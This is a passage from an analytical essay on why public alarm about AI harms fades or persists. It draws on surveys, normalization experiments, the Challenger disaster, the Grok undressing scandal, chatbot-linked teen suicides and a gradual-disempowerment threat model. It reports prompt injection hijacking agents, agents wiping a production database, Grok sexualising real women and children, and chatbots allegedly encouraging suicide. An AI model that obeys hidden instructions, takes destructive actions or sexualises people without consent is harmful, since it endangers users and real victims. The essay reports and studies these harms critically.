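The question also covers AI as a whole, so worry about one harm could replace worry about another without changing the total. Jobs seem to have become a larger part of that worry. The share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Pew Research Center reported that concern about AI was still rising among young adults in the June survey. None of this shows whether people worry more or less about deepfakes, persuasion or bots than they did in 2023.

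The Reuters Institute at Oxford asks a question closer to those fears in its 2026 *Digital News Report*, which draws on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets (Reuters Institute, 2026). In the United States, 65% agreed that they were concerned about what is real or fake on the internet, according to EMARKETER's *Social platforms overtake news sites, redefining digital media reach*. That is a high level of worry, but one year's figure can't show a trend, and the question covers ordinary lies as well as AI-made ones.

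Trust in news across the survey fell to 37%, the lowest since 2015, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). The fall is consistent with early warnings that deepfakes would make people doubt everything they see, but trust in news also depends on politics and on the quality of the news, and these figures can't isolate the effect of AI.

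### Resignation or acceptance?

Use of AI grew while concern stayed level. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026. It found that 49% used AI chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and 24% used one every day. Use of ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44%. Pew changed the wording of both questions in 2026, so the exact size of the latest increase is uncertain. The Online Citizen reports that use of chatbots for news also rose, to 10% across the Reuters Institute's survey.

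Worry about AI didn't fall, although it should have if people had got used to AI and come to accept it. In the February survey, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% thought it was advancing too slowly. If people were resigned to AI instead, they would still worry but go along with it because they didn't expect anyone to control it.

Many chatbot users also worry about AI. In Pew's February survey, 71% of adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure and 49% used chatbots. These shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% of adults, or about two in five chatbot users, must belong to both groups. The real overlap is probably larger. Adults under 30 use chatbots more than older adults do, but they were also more likely to expect AI to harm society (48%, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over).

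Americans' low confidence in institutions is also consistent with resignation. Two-thirds had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. About six in ten weren't confident that companies would develop and use it responsibly. In Rasmus Kleis Nielsen's *2026 Digital News Report out* (2026), the report's lead author, Jim Egan, describes people's responses to an uncertain news environment as "anxiety, disengagement, and cynicism", but also openness to new sources and formats.

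But many people use chatbots because they find them helpful. In the February survey, 30% of all adults, or about six in ten users, said chatbots helped their productivity, and only 5% of adults said they hurt it. Fewer people expected AI to affect them badly (31%) than expected it to be bad for society (40%). Someone who benefits from a chatbot and thinks most of the harm will fall on other people isn't necessarily resigned. They may be more like the drivers in Anthony Downs's example, who disliked smog but wanted to keep their cars.

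Rising use of AI is poor evidence that people approve of it, partly because some of that use isn't much of a choice. Six in ten adults read the AI summaries that search engines put at the top of results whether or not anyone asks for them. Among employed adults, 38% use chatbots for work, and some of their employers may expect it.

Resignation describes the American public better than acceptance does, but it is probably most accurate to say that people use AI because it is useful and still worry about where it is going. These survey questions don't measure whether people feel powerless, which is what separates resignation from an ordinary trade-off. Researchers could learn more by asking the same people every year how much they worry about deepfakes, AI persuasion and bots, and whether they think anything could be done about each. People would be resigned to deepfakes if worry stayed high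 while fewer and fewer believed anyone could stop them, and would have accepted them if worry fell while the harm continued.

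## Why would gradual arrival weaken alarm?

Psychologists and sociologists have proposed several explanations for why people might lose their alarm about a harm that hasn't gone away. Some predict that people will stop raising the subject but would still object if asked. Others predict that people would approve of the harm if asked, or at least call it less wrong than they used to. In *Living Above The Algorithm*, a review of 46 papers on AI, ethics and normalization, McLoughlin (2026) makes a similar distinction and gives slop as an example of something that can be normal without being ethical.

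The explanations also differ on whether slow change matters. When a harm arrives gradually, people usually also hear about it repeatedly and it keeps getting more common, so it is easy to mistake an effect of repetition or familiarity for an effect of gradual change.

| Explanation | What would change | Prediction | Does slow change matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow trends are hard to see | People don't notice the harm growing | Silence | Yes |
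| Common things stop counting | Borderline cases no longer seem like examples of the harm | Approval of borderline cases | No, only how common the harm is |
| Repetition dulls anger | A familiar wrong seems less wrong | Slight approval | No, only the number of exposures |
| Small steps hide wrongdoing | Observers miss each small breach | Silence | Yes |
| People make peace with what is in force | They find reasons to like it | Approval | No, the change comes at once |
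| Safe outcomes pass for safety | An organisation accepts more and more risk | Approval inside the organisation | Usually |
| Money | A company profits from what it polices | Looser rules, whatever the public thinks | No |

### A slow trend is hard to see

*Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu et al., 2025) showed people the climate history of a fictional town. Some saw a chart of its winter temperatures, and others saw a chart of whether the local lake had frozen each winter. The underlying trends were equally strong, but people who saw the lake chart thought climate change had affected the town more.

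Across experiments with 799 people, the difference was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). This means the average person who saw the lake chart would give a higher rating than about 66% of those who saw the temperatures. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the team's account of the research, adds that the lake group even thought the temperature had changed more, and that the result held with real data.

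A yes-or-no record seems to make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose a lake freezes in nine winters out of ten at the start of a century and in one out of ten at the end. Even if the odds changed slowly throughout, a chart shows a cluster of frozen winters followed by a cluster of ice-free ones, and people can easily see a break between them. In follow-up experiments with 398 people, those who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to report a sudden shift, and they agreed more about when it happened.

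The experiments didn't compare slow warming with fast warming. Both charts showed a gradual trend, and participants viewed the whole history in one sitting instead of living through it. The team also acknowledges that people may find a frozen lake more meaningful than a temperature, or easier to understand.

The gradual-arrival explanation fits bot traffic best. Bots' share of traffic had crept up for years before June 2026, when the announcement that bots had "passed" humans turned the slow rise into a yes-or-no event and made headlines. The explanation fits AI-written articles less well because they spread quickly after ChatGPT's release. The public can see hardly any trend in automated persuasion, since each person sees only their own conversations.

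### Common things stop counting

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed students a series of dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each one was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end of the range. When that share fell to 6%, students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Likewise, when unethical research proposals became rare, people rejected more of the borderline ones. Neither warning people about the change nor offering $10 to the most consistent participants removed the effect with the dots.

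Most AI harms have become more common. The team tested the effect of rising frequency only once, with 22 students and coloured dots. As the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50%, students became less likely to call the in-between dots blue. If people judge AI content the same way, someone who sees a lot of blatant slop will stop counting milder examples as slop. A yearly survey asking how often people see misleading AI content would then understate its growth, because respondents would use a narrower definition each year.

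The speed of the change made no clear difference. In another experiment, with 37 students, the blue dots became rare gradually for one group and abruptly for another. Compared with a group for whom nothing changed, judgments shifted by 15.9 in the gradual group and 15.3 in the abrupt one, on the scale of the team's statistical model. With so few participants, a modest difference is still possible, but the result suggests that this mechanism depends on how common something is rather than on how gradually it became so.

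How widely the effect applies is also uncertain. Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* cites experiments in which the effect appeared when people judged women's body size but not men's. It also describes later work by Levari in which the effect shrank or vanished when the range of examples in the rarer category widened at the same time. This matters for deepfakes, which have become more convincing as well as more common. FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, an entry on a site that coordinates repeat studies, nominates the 2018 experiments for replication with new data.

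Among the AI cases, political imagery is the best candidate for a narrowing of what people count as deception. It was a scandal in 2024 and an ordinary campaign expense in 2026. But voters may instead have learned to recognise the style, in which case their judgment has improved.

### Repetition takes away some of the anger

In the best test of repeated exposure, *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron texted 607 Americans five headlines a day for 15 days. The headlines described wrongdoing by companies, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. On day 16, participants rated how unethical the behaviour was, from 0 to 100, in eight headlines they had already received and eight new ones, all of them false.

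The familiar wrongs scored 79.4 and the new ones 80.9. Adjusted for differences between people and headlines, the gap was 1.43 points, or 0.12 standard deviations, about half as large as in earlier laboratory studies. If responses followed a bell curve, about 55% of people would judge the familiar wrongs less harshly.

More repetition lowered the rating further, but with diminishing returns. Each time the number of viewings of a headline doubled, the rating fell by about 0.55 points, so it was about 2.2 points lower after 16 viewings than after one. Reduced anger seems to explain most of the effect, accounting for 0.97 of the 1.43 points in the team's analysis. Another 0.25 came from the behaviour seeming less unusual. This kind of analysis can't prove causation, but it suggests that people were becoming numb to the wrongdoing more than they were coming to think it was common.

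Repetition also made the false headlines seem truer. Repeated headlines averaged 51.1 on a 100-point scale, compared with 47.3 for new ones, so people believed the reports slightly more while minding them slightly less. If that carries over to AI, a person who keeps reading about deepfakes might become more convinced that they are everywhere and less angry about each one. The belief that deepfakes are everywhere would also help a politician who wanted to dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

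*Misinformation and Morality* (Effron and Raj, 2020) had earlier found the same leniency towards people who spread falsehoods. Participants thought it less unethical to publish or share a fake-news headline if they had already seen it. This study is closer to the AI cases because it concerns spreading fakes, although participants gave their ratings minutes after first seeing the headline.

These experiments are good evidence that repetition softens moral judgment, but the effect is much too small to make a scandal seem routine. After two weeks of texts, people still rated the familiar wrongs 79 out of 100. Pillai and colleagues suspect that the effect adds up across the millions who read about the same viral scandal. But a larger audience doesn't make any one reader less angry, so the effect would matter mainly for people who already felt that complaining was barely worth the trouble.

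The numbing explanation fits synthetic content best, because the news describes such content as somebody's wrongdoing. The news seldom describes bot traffic that way. It does describe covert persuasion that way when someone exposes it, as with the Zurich experiment on Reddit, but readers can't become numb to persuasion that nobody reports.

### Small steps and big jumps

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) once seemed to provide the most direct evidence that people overlook wrongdoing when it develops gradually. Participants in its experiment played an auditor who approved or rejected estimates of the money in a jar of pennies, which always held about $10. For one group, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. For the other group, the estimates stayed accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. Auditors earned more by approving high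 estimates but risked a $5 penalty if a random check caught them.

In the last six rounds, both groups saw the same inflated estimates. The 38 people in the gradual group approved 52% of them, and the 38 in the abrupt group approved 24%. The paper reported similar results in three more experiments.

The finding has not held up. In February 2025 Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a site where Gino's collaborators account for their joint papers, that he had taken part in a failed direct replication of a representative study from the paper. He no longer stands by the paper's claims and said he had never had the raw data. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025 after investigating allegations of research misconduct, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties with star* (2025). Harvard's decision isn't itself evidence about this paper, but the failed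 replication is a reason not to cite the experiment as proof that gradual harms go unnoticed.

Other researchers disagree about whether people's own conduct slips gradually. Welsh and colleagues found that people were more likely to justify large breaches if they had worked up to them from small ones, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *The slippery slope is all downhill*. In one of their experiments, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, 73 students solved maths problems for cash under pay schemes that changed suddenly, gradually or not at all. But *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis and colleagues, 2017) reports four bribery experiments in which people were more likely to commit severe corruption when the chance came all at once than when they had started with minor forms.

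The studies may disagree because their tasks differed. A student can overstate a maths score a little more each round, while a large bribe may be easier to excuse as a single exception than as the latest in a series. These studies concern people who break rules themselves, so they are more relevant to a company that gradually loosens its own standards than to a public that watches it happen.

Little direct evidence supports the idea that gradual arrival weakens alarm. Of the experiments that compared gradual with abrupt change, one did not replicate, one found no clear difference, and the others had conflicting results.

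### Making peace with what is already in force

People often play up the good side of arrangements they can't avoid. In *Inaugurating Rationalization*, Laurin (2018) tested whether they do this more when a change takes effect. Three field studies, one of them preregistered, looked at a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a smoking ban in Ontario and the start of Donald Trump's first presidency. In each case, people rationalised the change more in the days just after it took effect than in the days just before.

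The short gap is the strength of the design because few San Franciscans can have learned much about life without plastic bottles in a few days. Experience of the ban is therefore unlikely to explain the change. But a few days is also too short to tell whether the effect lasts.

Unlike the explanations based on dulled attention, this one predicts approval, and it requires the change to take effect on a definite date. A harm that arrives gradually has no such date, so gradual arrival might even weaken this mechanism. The mechanism fits changes that users can't refuse, such as AI summaries at the top of search results, better than it fits bots or covert persuasion. McLoughlin describes a slower version, proposed by Hartzog and colleagues, in which routinely experiencing surveillance inclines people to find it acceptable and even desirable.

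If either process were strong, Americans' concern about AI should have fallen as they lived with it, but Pew's surveys show no fall since 2023. People could still have come to approve of particular uses, such as chatbots at work, while remaining worried about AI as a whole.

### How NASA got used to damaged seals

Organisations can lose their alarm in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. Diane Vaughan's account of the Challenger disaster begins with the space shuttle's booster rockets, which were built in segments. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments against hot gas. The joints were designed on the assumption that gas would not damage the rings at all, but engineers found damage after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981.

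When space shuttle engineers first found damage to an O-ring, they studied the ring, calculated that it could survive more damage than they had seen, relied on a second ring as a backup, and approved the next flight. Later damage no longer surprised them because it fell within what they had already accepted, and each safe return seemed to confirm the calculation. When worse damage appeared, they accepted that too after the same process. By January 1986, damage that would have alarmed the designers had become an ordinary finding.

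On the night before the space shuttle Challenger's launch, engineers at the company that made its boosters warned against flying in unusually cold weather, but managers overruled them. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven crew members (Wright, 2025, *Normalization of Deviance*).

Vaughan's explanation is unsettling because people mostly followed NASA's procedures, which turned a warning sign into an acceptable risk one decision at a time. The schedule mattered, but the explanation doesn't rely on managers knowingly breaking the rules to keep to it.

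The engineers' mistake was partly statistical. The shuttle had flown 24 times before the disaster without losing a crew. If each of those flights had carried a 5% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been about 29% (0.95^24). Even at a 12% risk per flight, it would have been nearly 5%. A reassuring record can therefore be compatible with a risk that nobody would knowingly accept.

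Security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's idea to AI agents in Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Language models are unreliable, and an attacker can hijack an agent through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page. Safe design therefore requires independent checks on whatever the model tries to do. Rehberger argues that companies increasingly skip those checks or drop human oversight because "it worked last time", and that competition and cost-cutting add to the pressure. Agents have already wiped a production database and formatted hard drives, but none of these incidents was a disaster on the scale of Challenger.

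In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection without a headline-grabbing case of real economic harm.

Rehberger's essay argues from examples and does not measure how companies behave. Vendors warn users that an agent might compromise their computers, and Rehberger treats their decision to sell the product anyway as a sign of drift. The warnings could also mean that vendors still see the danger and have decided that the benefits outweigh it. That may be reckless, but it differs from what happened at NASA, where people came to believe the damage was safe.

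A company's internal records could show whether it was learning or drifting in Vaughan's sense. It would be drifting if it let agents do more without human approval after quiet months in which its defences hadn't improved. If it waited until tests showed that new defences worked, it would be learning.

Agents are the one AI case that closely resembles the space shuttle case, because developers have security principles they can depart from and a run of successes to reassure them. OpenAI used slightly similar reasoning when it released the full GPT-2 after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The public's exposure to slop and bots is much less like the shuttle case, because nobody approves each exposure.

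### When the company that polices a harm also sells it

Rules can loosen even if everyone is as alarmed as before. A company that polices a harm may begin to sell a product that causes it, and strict rules then cost the company money. This explanation doesn't require the public to think or feel differently, so surveys can't test it.

This could happen in all three AI cases. Meta and YouTube set rules for AI video while promoting their own AI video products, and OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion while selling a persuasive chatbot. Companies that offer agents also have a reason to want websites to admit automated visitors.

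A company may profit from looser AI rules without having loosened them for that reason, and the evidence from timing is mixed. Google softened its tone on AI text shortly before it put AI answers into its own search results, but it barely changed the written rule. Meta and YouTube both had AI video products by 2026, yet they tightened their rules that year, so commercial interest doesn't always loosen rules.

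The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that companies restrict AI content that annoys their users or advertisers but spare the kind they sell. Meta's exemption for obviously unreal video fits this claim, as does the strictness of Deezer and Tidal, music services that have less to gain from AI songs than a company that makes generators. But Deezer also sells an AI detector, which its strictness helps to advertise. YouTube's plan to stop paying for AI music is harder to explain this way, because its owner, Google, also makes AI tools.

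Financial interests can sustain alarm as well as weaken it. Security companies, for example, publicise rising bot counts.

A fairer test would track each company's rules before and after it launched an AI product, and compare them with the rules of similar companies that had launched none. Even this would give a rough answer at best, because there are few large platforms and they copy one another.

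### What an experiment on AI harms would need to show

None of the experiments above used an AI harm. Testing gradual arrival itself would require separating it from total exposure, which a simple design can do. Two groups use an imitation social media feed with 100 posts a day. For the first group, AI-generated posts rise by 5 a day, from 5 on day 1 to 50 on day 10. The second group gets 5 a day for five days and then 50 a day for five days. By the end of day 10, both groups have seen 275 AI posts and are getting 50 a day.

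The abrupt group has had longer to get used to the higher level, so both feeds should continue at 50 a day for several more weeks. A third group would stay at 5 throughout. The researchers would then need three separate measures:

1. **Unprompted complaints**, such as how often people press a button to report a post.
2. **Direct judgments**, from asking people how acceptable the posts are.
3. **Harm**, such as how many false claims from the feed people have come to believe.

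If the gradual group complained less than the abrupt group but judged the posts just as harshly when asked, slow arrival would have produced silence. If it also judged them less harshly, slow arrival would have produced approval. If its members believed fewer of the false claims, they would have adapted, and complaining less would be reasonable. Belief in the false claims is therefore a test of adaptation, as mood was in Moore and colleagues' weather study.

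The same design would work for the other two fears. A chatbot could push a political view a little harder each day or at full strength from the start, and a forum could fill with automated accounts slowly or overnight.

The study would have to be large. If gradual arrival had as large an effect as the choice of chart did in Liu and colleagues' experiments, about 100 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. If the difference between groups were only 0.12 standard deviations, as small as the effect of repetition in Pillai and colleagues' study, the same chance would require about 1,100 per group. Researchers would also need to tell participants beforehand that they might see AI-generated posts, which the Zurich team did not do on Reddit. That might make people more watchful, but it would not necessarily invalidate the experiment, since students in Levari and colleagues' study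 changed what they counted as blue even after being warned that blue dots would become rare.

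## Which AI harms did not become accepted?

Gradual arrival is not enough to make people accept a harm. Sexual deepfakes and chatbots that endanger children both spread over several years, yet governments were still tightening the rules on them in 2026.

### Seven years of weak response

The first deepfakes were pornographic. In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting videos with celebrities' faces on porn performers' bodies, and Reddit banned the forum devoted to them in February 2018. Elections still became the main worry about deepfakes, although 96% of the 14,678 deepfake videos that the security company Deeptrace counted online in 2019 were pornography made without the consent of the person shown.

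A few US states passed laws starting in 2019, but Congress did not. Meanwhile, the software became much easier to use. "Nudifier" apps and websites use AI to turn an ordinary photo of someone into a fake nude, and by 2023 teenage boys were using them on their classmates. In January 2024, one post of sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift drew more than 45 million views on X before the platform took it down.

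"Neglect" describes these years better than "acceptance", because there were no rules yet to loosen. But the delay makes it harder to explain why sexual deepfakes eventually caused so much alarm. They had real, identifiable victims from the start, but that didn't produce a strong response for about seven years.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, made it a federal crime to knowingly publish real or AI-made intimate images of someone without their consent. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images and any copies within 48 hours of a request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this duty, sent warning letters to a dozen websites that month. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained how victims could report platforms that missed the deadline.

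### Grok undressed people in public

In late December 2025, an update to xAI's chatbot Grok made it easy for people on X to alter photos of strangers. Many users asked it to undress women, and some asked it to undress children. Booth cites an estimate that Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample to estimate that Grok had produced about 23,000 sexualised images of children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, treats that figure as a minimum. Unlike nudifier sites, which people use in private, Grok often posted its pictures publicly, as replies to the woman's own photo.

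| Where | What the authorities did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia and Indonesia | Blocked Grok in January 2026 | Restored access within weeks |
| United Kingdom | The regulator Ofcom opened an investigation in January, and ministers promised to bring a law against creating such images into force | Ofcom had not reached a decision by mid-October |
| European Union | The Commission opened an investigation of X, and the EU banned nudifiers from 2 December | The investigation was still open in December |
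| Minnesota | Banned nudification technology | xAI sued in July to block the law |

X first put the responsibility on users. Its Safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom could fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever was greater. xAI then limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers and said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

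These changes did not stop the abuse completely. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters found Grok still sexualised people even when users said those people had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit images still on the platform.

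Vergnolle argues that Europe already had a law that should have prevented the scandal. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create, but none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Internal documents reportedly showed that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

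### Tolerance fell, but the abuse probably didn't

A new EU rule bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. On the day the rule took effect, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. The sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, including 6.3 million from the EU. Nobody publishes a yearly count of victims, so data on the tools is the best evidence of how common the abuse is.

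Mantzarlis and a colleague also tested ten sites by uploading a photorealistic image of a person who didn't exist. None rejected the image for its content, eight began undressing the person without requiring payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The person was invented so that nobody would be harmed, so the test couldn't show whether a site would have refused a photo of a real person who hadn't consented. The sites' main safeguard seemed to be asking users to confirm that they had consent.

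The first day is too early to judge a ban, and NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that one site, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have been taken down. But the industry had not shrunk noticeably before the ban either. In July 2025, WIRED reported an Indicator analysis in which 85 nudifier sites together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month. One visitor can make several visits, so that figure can't be compared directly with the 38 million visits to the top sites in October 2026, but it gives no reason to think use had fallen.

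The nudifier industry could also still advertise on mainstream platforms. Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for nudifiers in 2026, many from repeat offenders who were easy to detect, according to Mantzarlis (2026) in *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*. Mantzarlis (2025) estimated in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* that nudifiers earned up to $36 million a year.

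For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) looked for victims instead, searching 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in Parliament. However, manipulated images were live for only eight women, or about 3% of those in Parliament. Many of the other results were pages that placed a nudifier next to a politician's portrait, or old search entries whose content may have been deleted or never existed. A page that invites people to undress a named woman is harmful even if nobody does, but the harm is different from that of a published image.

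Shultz and colleagues argue that European rules fail because they act after the damage is done, rely on victims to find and report the images, and put the strictest duties on the largest platforms. Much of the material is on small, often offshore sites. The ban on nudifiers addresses the first problem, and the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep the tools off their services.

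Grok probably makes fewer of these images than in January, because most users lost access to its image tools. Laws on sexual deepfakes in general have become much stricter, but there is no good evidence that the abuse has fallen. This harm therefore belongs in the "still alarming" category from the first section.

### Chatbots and children

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where people talk to AI characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Other families brought similar cases.

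These lawsuits allege that chatbots contributed to the deaths, which is hard to prove. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders, agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others, so no jury decided what had caused those deaths. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Many of them would have been in distress without a chatbot, so the estimate doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT harms.

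Companies and lawmakers moved much faster than they had on sexual deepfakes. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats that November, 13 months after Garcia sued. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children regularly that they are talking to software, and has allowed people harmed by a violation to sue.

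These measures concentrated on children and people in crisis. Ordinary emotional reliance on chatbots grew with much less notice and, unlike the deaths, mostly didn't lead to rules. Posts about it on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum had been rising for nearly a year before it drew wide attention.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Futurism noted that investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC is to buy the platform for over $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a company statement from 2 December. Disney is to pay another $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. A court still has to approve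 both deals, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

Much of the dispute over the sale concerned users' conversations. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the number of accounts at 21 million. Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions for handling user data, but Rijo (2026) found none in the draft contract (*Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). Character.AI now says the buyer will not receive any accounts or data belonging to users under 18.

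The lawsuits and investigations may well have contributed to Character.AI's bankruptcy, but the company had also restricted its teenage users and was competing with much richer companies. Even if the bankruptcy were a penalty for harming children, it would be a limited one, since the service is due to continue under its new owner.

### What separates these harms from the others?

The table lists five features that might explain why some AI harms stayed alarming. It compares two that did, sexual deepfakes and chatbots used by minors, with the forms of synthetic content, automated persuasion and bot traffic that have alarmed people least. As explained in earlier sections, nobody has shown that those three do serious damage, so "accepted" here means only that alarm about them is low.

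| Feature | Sexual deepfakes | Chatbots and minors | AI campaign ads | Campaign chatbots | AI agents | Separates the groups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victims | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No | No | Mostly |
| Sharp triggering event | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Weakly |
| Existing legal category | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Weakly |
| Someone to hold liable | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | No |
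| Remedy that costs the industry little | Sometimes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Identifiable victims best distinguish the harms that did not become accepted from those that did. A politician misquoted in an AI ad is also identifiable, but usually has the money and audience to reply. It is much harder to name someone whose vote a chatbot changed.

Triggering events matter less than one might expect. The fake Biden robocall led to a large fine, and the University of Zurich's secret experiment on Reddit caused fury, but campaigns went on to use AI more. Both events exposed a deception, but neither had a victim whose injury was easy to see. The deaths and the Grok images did have such victims, which suggests that an event has more effect when it shows somebody being hurt.

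The response to a harm is probably faster when it fits an existing legal category. Laws against child sexual abuse material already covered some of what Grok produced. Garcia's lawyers had to argue that a chatbot was a product, like a faulty appliance, and in May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. No comparable law covers changing someone's mind with a long, factual argument.

Liability and the cost of compliance don't distinguish the harms that became accepted from those that didn't. Political sponsors and chatbot vendors are easy to find, while the people behind many nudifier sites are not. An AI disclaimer costs a campaign almost nothing, but most ads didn't have one. xAI could restrict Grok's image tool and keep the rest of its business, whereas a nudifier site that stopped undressing people in images would have nothing left to sell. Cost may still affect which companies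 comply, even if it doesn't affect how alarmed people are.

### Five cases are very few

If a coin toss decided whether each case had a feature, that feature would have nothing to do with alarm but would still match the division between these two groups perfectly about once in 32 tries. With five such features, the chance that at least one matches is about 15%. Anyone who already knows the outcomes can also choose features that fit them, or count a "partly" as a yes or a no to improve the fit.

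Having identifiable victims isn't enough to keep a harm from becoming accepted. Sexual deepfakes had such victims during the years when they were neglected, and email fraud has had them for decades without causing anything like the outrage over Grok. The two harms that stayed alarming may also have done so because they involve children, whom the public and legislators are especially willing to protect. These five cases aren't enough to distinguish the effect of involving children from the effect of having identifiable victims.

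Deepfake fraud against adults would be a useful test. It is clearly a crime with identifiable victims, but the culprits are often hard to find and few victims are children. If it continues to alarm people as it becomes common, identifiable victims would look more important. If people come to treat it like ordinary phishing, the involvement of children would look like the better explanation.

Both harms also grew gradually and hurt people before a visible event drew attention to them. This fits a weaker version of the gradual-arrival claim, in which gradual growth delays a response but does not prevent one.

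### Could they still become routine?

For now, norms against sexual deepfakes seem to be getting stronger. In July, Masnick argued on Techdirt that Minnesota's law was badly drafted and probably unconstitutional, but also that people who use nudifiers deserve to be shunned. Masnick thought that "the shunning here is still catching up to the technology".

Enforcement has been weaker. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against intimate-image deepfakes. But nine months after opening its investigation of X, it was still deciding whether the platform had broken the law. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament who has been a target of deepfakes, told reporters that an unenforced ban "is like a speed limit without speed cameras", as NewsIreland.EU reports.

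Regulators' decisions about large companies have to survive in court, so long delays don't mean that regulators have accepted the abuse. But strict laws could make the problem look solved while the tools stay popular. If complaints and press coverage fall over the next few years while nudifiers still draw tens of millions of visits a month, sexual deepfakes will have become accepted without being resolved. The equivalent sign for chatbots would be that attention to children's safety falls while the number of children in crisis who turn to them stays the same or grows. Nobody regularly publishes a count of those children.

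## What does this record predict for larger risks?

Slop, persuasive chatbots and bot traffic are minor troubles next to an existential risk, one that could end in human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. People's response to the smaller harms may or may not be a guide to how they would respond to a larger one. Four views of the larger risks lead to different predictions:

- Society will absorb slow but far more serious risks in the same way, and notice too late.
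- Gradual arrival gives people time to adapt, so the record is reassuring.
- The largest risks may arrive as sudden shocks, and the record has little bearing on those.
- Alarms that came to nothing have made people less likely to believe a true warning.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe in which no AI system ever seizes power. People lose influence over the economy, culture and government because these stop needing them. The argument has six steps:

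1. Economies, cultures and states mostly serve people today, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them in line partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because none of them can run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Some institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
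5. Trouble spreads from one area to another. A company that grows rich through AI can lobby for rules that make it richer.
6. If everything drifts in the same direction, people may permanently lose the ability to shape their own future.

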